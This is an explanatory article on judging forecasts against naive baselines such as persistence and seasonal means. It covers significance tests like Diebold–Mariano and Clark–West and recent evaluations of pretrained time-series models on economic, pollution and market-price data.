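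Persistence was the only baseline, and it ignores the seasonal growth of vegetation. The network's inputs include the day of the year, the location and the vegetation type, so the network could beat persistence just by learning the normal seasonal cycle.

Noise in the satellite measurements makes persistence even easier to beat. The network's RMSE was 0.30 just one day ahead, when leaf area can hardly have changed. If most of that error is measurement noise, the noise accounts for about two thirds of the network's squared error at 30 days. A persistence forecast's error includes noise from both the value carried forward and the value being predicted. A seasonal mean over 20 years averages out nearly all of the noise in the forecast itself.

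The published figures are not enough to calculate the seasonal mean's RMSE, but the network's gain over it depends heavily on that value. If the RMSE were 0.50, the network's squared error would be 48% lower than the seasonal mean's. At 0.45 it would be 36% lower, and at 0.40 only 19% lower. At 0.36, the network would be no more accurate than the seasonal mean.

The network often seems to have stayed too close to a normal year. At 30 days, it underestimated the greening of central grasslands in spring, when rainfall was above normal, and overestimated their leaf area in summer, when rainfall was below normal. A seasonal mean would probably have made the same mistakes. But the network also correctly predicted unusually low leaf area in January 2024 a month ahead, which a seasonal mean could not have done. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, but the comparison with persistence can't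 show how much.

The reported R-squared of 0.82 is not conclusive, because it measures the forecast against the mean, which is an even weaker baseline. R-squared was only 0.73 for grassland, about 0.65 for shrubs and 0.53 to 0.55 for crops. The higher overall figure may partly reflect the permanent difference between forests and semi-desert. Ruan and Lu had the data for a better test, since 20 years of satellite records are enough to calculate a seasonal mean and a blend for every location.

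### The case for keeping the baseline simple

A fitted blend isn't entirely naive. ENSO-CLIPER selected from 14 candidate predictors for each of 480 forecasts, and it can follow an El Niño from one part of the Pacific to another. Landsea and Knaff accept that some readers will see it as more than a combination of persistence and the mean, but they reply that it contains no physics and is still simpler than its rivals. That seems right for deciding whether to pay for a complex model, though "no skill" is an odd description of a method that took research to construct.

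Fitting also gives the analyst choices, and a badly fitted blend can be a weaker baseline than persistence. Forecasts of real exchange rates did worse than persistence when they used estimated speeds of reversion. For sunlight on the Greek island of Tilos, Voyant and colleagues found that the blend had an error of 19.3% at 15 minutes ahead, compared with 13.5% for persistence. At 75 minutes the blend was far better, with an error of 25.0% against 58.9%. The blend may have failed at the shortest horizon because their formula minimises the error in the clear-sky index rather than in the sunlight itself.

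Tuning may matter less when the blend has only one weight. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues tested baselines on 2020 after fitting them to 2019, and again after fitting them to 2020 itself. Fitting to the test year gives an unfair advantage, but the results changed only slightly. ENSO-CLIPER can overfit much more because it has many candidate predictors. Knaff and Landsea reduced its expected accuracy to allow for this, but their correction counted only the predictors kept in each equation, not all those tested.

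A common baseline is useful even if it isn't the best one. Nguyen and Müsgens read 320 solar papers in full and had to exclude 96 because they used a different error measure or baseline. If every group builds its own sophisticated blend as a baseline, readers won't be able to compare their results, but plain persistence can still serve as a common reference for papers written 20 years from now.

Persistence can also contribute to a forecast's value. National weather services correctly warned of the effects of the 1997–98 El Niño half a year ahead, largely because such events tend to last into the northern winter and peak then. Someone preparing for floods benefits from that warning whether or not it took any skill. Landsea and Knaff therefore judged usefulness separately from skill, so a forecast could be useful without being skilful. Their test of usefulness was whether the RMSE for Niño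 3.4 was below 1.0 °C, and ENSO-CLIPER passed it up to five months ahead.

### Reporting several baselines at each horizon

A forecaster can meet most of these objections by reporting more than one baseline. A paper could give the RMSE of its forecast, persistence, the seasonal mean and the blend at every horizon, in the units of the index. Including persistence keeps the results comparable with older work, and comparing the forecast with the blend shows how much the forecast adds. Readers can then calculate any ratio or R-squared gain themselves. Sea-ice researchers would add the trend line, and anyone forecasting monthly average prices would add the last daily price.

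An author who uses several baselines may also put only the most flattering result in the abstract. Naming the main baseline before the test prevents this. Panahi and Bracco did something similar when they fixed the criteria for four comparisons in advance and treated nearly all the others as exploratory.

Voyant and colleagues advise forecasters to try all the simple methods and use the best, or else to justify their choice. Choosing the best method on the test data makes the baseline slightly too strong, because the choice uses hindsight. This advantage should be small with three or four simple methods and a long test. If the test is short, researchers can avoid it by choosing the baseline for each horizon on earlier data, as a forecaster would have to choose a model.

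## How to tell whether a gain over persistence is real

A forecast can beat even a demanding baseline by luck or because of how the analyst set up the test. A model can also lose to persistence even though it captures a real pattern. Statistical tests can help distinguish these cases, but they often need more data than forecasters have.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the usual test in 1995. It asks whether two forecasts have the same expected error, and it takes four steps:

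1. For each date, subtract persistence's squared error from the model's squared error.
2. Average these differences over the test.
3. Estimate the standard error of the average. If the forecasts don't overlap, this is usually the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of forecasts.
4. Divide the average by its standard error. In a long test, two equally accurate forecasts would give a result beyond about ±2 only 5% of the time.

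The same steps work with absolute errors.

Sitaula and Opitz applied the test to their forecasts of the S&P 500 over 966 trading days. They averaged ten trained copies of their best LSTM, and its squared error exceeded persistence's by 79.5 squared index points a day. The test statistic was 1.35. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, a value at least that far from zero would occur 18% of the time.

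This result doesn't show that the network and persistence are equally accurate. The statistic implies a standard error of about 59, so the true difference in mean squared error could plausibly lie between −36 and 195. Relative to persistence's mean squared error of 2,826, the network's true gain is roughly between −7% and +1%. Nearly four years of daily data are therefore enough to rule out a large gain, but not one of about 1%.

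A simple calculation shows how long a test has to be. Suppose the predicted changes have the ideal size, the changes are normally distributed and the forecasts don't overlap. If the true gain over persistence is G, the expected test statistic after P forecasts is about

√(PG ÷ (4 − 2G))

A forecaster has roughly an even chance of a significant result when this equals 2:

| True gain over persistence | Forecasts needed | Years, one month ahead | Years, five years ahead |
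|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 130 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 310 | 26 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 72 | 6 | 360 |
| 50% | 24 | 2 | 120 |

### Overlapping forecasts

The last column assumes that each five-year forecast starts when the previous one ends, but most researchers make a new forecast every month. Twenty years of monthly data then give about 180 five-year forecasts, but only four non-overlapping five-year periods. Consecutive forecasts share 59 of their 60 months, so if one beats persistence, the next usually does too.

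Treating the 180 results as independent can make the standard error too small by a factor of about √60, or 7.7. A test statistic of 7 may then be no stronger evidence than a correctly computed statistic of 1.

The usual remedy is to include the correlations between nearby differences when estimating the standard error. For a 60-month horizon, that means estimating 59 correlations from a few separate periods. A common small-sample correction also multiplies the test statistic by

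√((P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) ÷ P)

This factor is almost exactly 1 for 966 one-day forecasts, but 0.67 for 180 forecasts made 60 months ahead.

How researchers handle overlap can change the conclusion. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, simulated unpredictable series and applied a test of predictability that should give a false positive 10% of the time. With one widely used method for handling overlap, the false-positive rate was 12% at six months and 31% at 36 months, while with another it stayed close to 10%. A statistically significant gain at a horizon of several years is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers explain how they handled overlap.

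### Why a model can lose even when changes are predictable

Clark and West mainly address a different problem, which arises when persistence is a special case of the model. For example, a regression that predicts changes gives the persistence forecast if all its coefficients are zero.

Let y be the actual change and f the change that the model predicts. Persistence has a squared error of y², and the model has a squared error of (y − f)². Persistence's error exceeds the model's by

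y² − (y − f)² = 2yf − f²

If y is the actual change and f is the model's forecast of it, persistence has a squared error of y² and the model has (y − f)², or y² − 2yf + f². When changes are unpredictable, 2yf averages zero but f² is never negative, so the model's expected squared error is higher than persistence's by the average of f². This extra error comes entirely from estimating coefficients whose true value is zero, as when an unnecessary drift is added to a random walk.

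Clark and West ran simulations in which they estimated a model with two coefficients from 120 months of unpredictable data, then used it to make 144 forecasts. Persistence had a lower squared error than the model in 90% of the simulations.

The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test will therefore detect predictability too rarely. In these simulations, it gave false positives 0.3% of the time, when it should have given them 10% of the time. When Clark and West added a degree of predictability typical of exchange rates, the test detected it only 9% of the time.

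The correction subtracts the average of f², the squared predicted change, from the model's mean squared error before comparing it with persistence's. The difference between the two errors is then the average of 2yf, where y is the actual change. This average is positive when the predicted and actual changes tend to have the same sign. The analyst divides it by its standard error and concludes, at the 5% level, that changes are predictable if the result exceeds 1.645. With the correction, the test detected real predictability 48% of the time, up from 9%.

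An invented example with four forecasts shows the calculation:

| Actual change (y) | Predicted change (f) | Persistence's squared error | Model's squared error | f² | 2yf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 24 |
| −3 | −2 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 | 25 | 9 | −12 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | −4 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The model's mean squared error is 9.0, which is 20% higher than persistence's. After the correction it is 9.0 − 6.5 = 2.5, which is 5.0 lower than persistence's. The standard error of this difference is 7.0, so the test statistic is only 0.7, and the four forecasts don't show that the changes are predictable. If 100 forecasts had the same average and spread, the statistic would be 3.6, which is strong evidence that the changes are partly predictable.

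Even then, the model would be 20% less accurate than persistence. The Clark–West test checks whether the model's inputs contain any information about future changes, not whether its forecasts, made with coefficients estimated from limited data, are more accurate than persistence. Someone who has to act on the forecasts should look at the uncorrected errors.

Clark and West used differences in interest rates to forecast monthly changes in the dollar's exchange rate against four currencies. The model had a lower squared error than a no-change forecast only for the Canadian dollar. After the correction, they found significant predictability for both the Canadian dollar and the Swiss franc, even though the no-change forecast had been more accurate for the franc.

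A positive Clark–West result can still be useful, because it suggests that the only problem with the forecasts may be that the predicted changes are too large. In the invented example, using 38% of each predicted change would have turned the 20% loss into a 13% gain. But the 38% was calculated with hindsight, and a forecaster would have to estimate the share from earlier data.

The ordinary test suits futures prices and expert forecasts better than the corrected one, because they have no coefficients that an analyst could set to zero to get persistence.

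If the only question is whether changes are predictable, the analyst may not need an out-of-sample test. Hansen and Timmermann proved in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* that, in large samples, the usual out-of-sample statistic is almost the same as the difference between two ordinary regression test statistics, one from all the data and one from the initial estimation period. An ordinary test on all the data is more likely to detect predictability than an out-of-sample test. However, it doesn't protect against choosing predictors after looking at the same data, and it doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts would have been.

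### The dispute over stock returns

Researchers have long disagreed about whether US stock market returns are predictable. Many variables correlate with later returns, including valuation ratios and interest rates. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch argued that these correlations were misleading, because none of the variables predicted returns out of sample better than the historical average did.

Using the average return as the baseline amounts to a trend forecast for the price level, which is a stricter baseline than an unchanged price. If the average monthly return is a tenth of its standard deviation, a forecaster who knows only that average already has a mean squared error about 1% lower than a forecast of no change.

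Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that many of the regressions do beat the historical average under sensible restrictions. One restricts the signs of the coefficients, so that a noisy estimate can't reverse a relationship that theory predicts, and another restricts the sign of the forecast return. These restrictions reduce estimation error, much as assuming a half-life did for real exchange rates.

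The resulting R-squareds were small, but Campbell and Thompson consider them valuable to an investor who weighs average return against variance. To see why, let S be the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation. Let γ measure the investor's dislike of risk. If the investor always chooses the best share of wealth to hold in stocks, the expected return above the safe asset is

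Without forecasts: S² ÷ γ

With forecasts: (S² + R²) ÷ (γ(1 − R²))

R² should therefore be judged relative to S², not relative to 1. If S is 0.1 for monthly returns, S² is 0.01, and an R² of 0.005 raises the expected excess return by about half. With γ at 3, the expected excess return rises from 0.33% to 0.50% a month, a gain of about 2 percentage points a year. Half of that increase compensates for taking more risk.

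The formula assumes that the investor knows the true relationship, pays nothing to trade, and makes large bets. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4.5%, the share of wealth in stocks would typically range from about 20% to 130%, so the investor would sometimes have to borrow.

An R-squared of 0.005 can be valuable but nearly impossible to confirm. By the earlier calculation, it would take about 3,200 months of data, or more than 260 years, to have an even chance of a significant result. Over a 20-year period, even a forecaster who knew the true relationship would have a 29% chance of doing worse than the historical average. In the working-paper version, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson also noted that a variable that does predict returns can easily do badly for a long time.

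This weakens Goyal and Welch's argument from poor out-of-sample results, but it makes good results equally unreliable. Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov later re-examined 29 predictors from newer papers, along with the original ones, using data up to 2021. More than a third of the newer predictors were no longer statistically significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did badly out-of-sample. A few still did reasonably well, but with dozens of candidates, a few probably would by chance. The case that a small R-squared would be useful is therefore much stronger than the case that any particular predictor can deliver one.

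### How the design of a test can change the result

A single test period can give a very different result from repeated forecasts. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) examines forecasts of daily particle pollution in Elche, Spain. It compares persistence with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and SARIMA, a standard statistical model with a seasonal cycle.

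They first trained XGBoost once on 2017–2022 and tested it on 2023. Then they repeated the exercise with a rolling origin, retraining it every month from 2020 to 2023 on the data available by then. The table shows skill relative to persistence, based on RMSE:

| Days ahead | XGBoost, single split | XGBoost, rolling origin | SARIMA, rolling origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 to 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.03 |
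| 3 | 0.23 to 0.30 | −0.02 | Positive |
| 5 to 7 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.14 | Up to 0.20 |

In the single split, XGBoost seemed to beat persistence easily at every horizon. In the rolling test, its one-day forecasts did not beat persistence in 34 of 47 months, and SARIMA was more accurate than XGBoost at every horizon.

The paper's title slightly overstates this result. García Crespi and colleagues don't report SARIMA's skill on the single split, so only the ranking of XGBoost and persistence clearly reversed. The two tests also cover different years, and the rolling test began with much less training data, from years with many missing daily readings. Part of the difference may come from the data rather than the test design. The researchers also averaged the monthly skill scores, so a few bad months could strongly affect the result, although the median one-day score was negative too.

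SARIMA's skill a week ahead may be less impressive than it looks. A skill of 0.19 to 0.20 on RMSE means its squared error is about 35% lower than that of persistence. A blend of the last value and the mean would achieve the same reduction if the autocorrelation at that horizon were about 0.3, which is plausible for daily pollution.

Sitaula and Opitz identify two other practices that can make a model look better than it is. Some researchers remove noise from the test prices as well as the training prices, so they score the model against a smoothed series that nobody could have traded. Others train the same network many times and report only the best run. In Sitaula and Opitz's 180 runs of single-layer recurrent networks, the best run had an RMSE of 52.99, just below persistence's 53.16, but the average for every configuration was above 56.

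By their estimate, the two practices together could lower a network's reported RMSE from about 55 to about 34. Without a persistence forecast for comparison, readers could not tell that anything was wrong.

### Pretrained models on ordinary series

The newest machine-learning forecasters are neural networks trained on huge collections of time series. They can forecast a new series without further training, and in results from 2025 and 2026 they clearly beat naive forecasts on many kinds of data.

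*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests, with 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets, many of them about energy, retail sales and cloud computing. A model's score is 1 minus the geometric mean of its error ratios relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

*TempoPFN* (2025) reports that two models trained only on artificial series scored 26% and 28% on absolute error, or error ratios of 0.74 and 0.72. By September 2026, the third-ranked model scored 47%, according to *t0* (2026), though that score probably covers forecasts of whole ranges of outcomes rather than single forecasts. Since then, *Timestral* (2026) has reported the best results so far on fev-bench and two other broad benchmarks. On one of those, the 97-task GIFT-Eval, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) found that three pretrained models beat every statistical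 and neural baseline listed.

How large the gain looks depends on the baseline. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested Google's TimesFM-3 on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, up to 18 months ahead. The table compares its mean absolute scaled error, 0.929, with those of other methods:

| Compared with | Error of that method | TimesFM-3's error is |
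|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 29% lower |
| Persistence after seasonal adjustment | 1.092 | 15% lower |
| Automatic ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 0.939 | 1% lower |
| Second-placed M4 entry, from 2018 | 0.889 | 4% higher |

The gain over persistence is real, but a standard statistical model achieves nearly all of it. TimesFM-3 had a larger advantage when the methods were given only the last 24 months of each series. Its error was then 11% lower than that of automatic ARIMA, which had too little data to estimate a seasonal pattern.

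The models may also have seen some of the test data during training. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models had never appeared in any model's training data. They therefore ran another test on 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ended. TimesFM-3's error was 0.68 times that of the seasonal naive forecast and automatic ARIMA's was 0.60 times, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

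The seasonal naive forecast is an easy baseline to beat on such data because it ignores up to a year of recent movement. If the series were random walks, carrying the last value forward would give about 0.74 times the seasonal naive error over the same 18 months. TimesFM-3's gain over persistence may therefore be closer to 10% than to its 32% gain over the seasonal naive forecast. It did badly on a few series because it extended a recent movement, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, too far.

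Persistence can also be much more accurate than other methods when growth has stopped. Ebrahim and colleagues generated series that rise along an S-shaped curve and then level off near a value of 200. In the tests with 200 past values, the series had already flattened before the forecasts began. TimesFM-3 predicted a fall to 128 over the next 48 periods, and its average error was 7.5 times that of persistence. Two other pretrained models had errors 5 and 11 times as large as persistence's. When the series were still climbing, persistence had up to 5.7 times the error of the best method over 12 periods.

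### Market prices

Persistence has held up much better on market prices. In Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 comparison from November 2026, every regression and neural network had an average RMSE ratio between 1.02 and 1.11.

Pretrained models did no better in a larger test from the same month. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, used five of them to forecast Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures from 5 minutes to two hours ahead. Each model received the past data in four forms, for a total of 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market. Upadhyay fixed the analysis in advance and used test data from January 2025 to spring 2026.

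When 160 models are compared with persistence, some should appear to beat it by chance. If all were exactly as accurate as persistence, about eight would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. But none had a lower average absolute error than persistence. With ordinary prices as input, the error ratios ranged from 1.02 to 1.15, and the best ratio with any input was 1.007. A test that accounts for picking the best of many models also showed no evidence of skill.

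The models' main problem was predicting changes that were too large. On earlier data, Upadhyay rescaled a set of forecasts by the factor that worked best in hindsight. Even then the lowest ratio was 0.9965, so the forecasts contained little information about the direction of change.

Other measures made the same forecasts look skilful. The correlation between forecast and actual prices was above 0.9996 for every model, but it was even higher for persistence. Another measure compared the ranking of forecasts made at different times within a day with the ranking of the actual changes, and a simple forecast that prices would return to their average scored 0.35 on it at 30 minutes.

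That score is almost entirely an artefact. If a random walk is higher at 11:00 than at most other times that day, it must have fallen afterwards or risen beforehand, so within a completed day, high prices tend to be followed by falls. A trader at 11:00 doesn't yet know how the price compares with the rest of the day. When Upadhyay gave the price changes random signs, which removes any real predictability of direction, about 95% of the score remained.

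A failure to find skill means little if the test could not have detected it, so Upadhyay planted artificial patterns in the data to check whether the models could find them. The models picked up part of a strong pattern five minutes ahead but did worse at 30 minutes, so the results don't rule out weak patterns.

Upadhyay reports that other researchers reached similar conclusions in 2026. Four pretrained models failed to beat a random walk on 19 bonds and currencies, and gains on individual US shares were small and rare. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) found that such models often forecast the wrong size for daily share returns, although some models' forecasts contain weak information about direction.

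Volatility is more predictable than returns, and one pretrained model forecast it five minutes ahead with an error 2% to 3% below that of a standard volatility model. But Upadhyay had prepared the pretrained model's inputs using a weighted average of recent squared returns, and that average alone was more accurate than the pretrained model.
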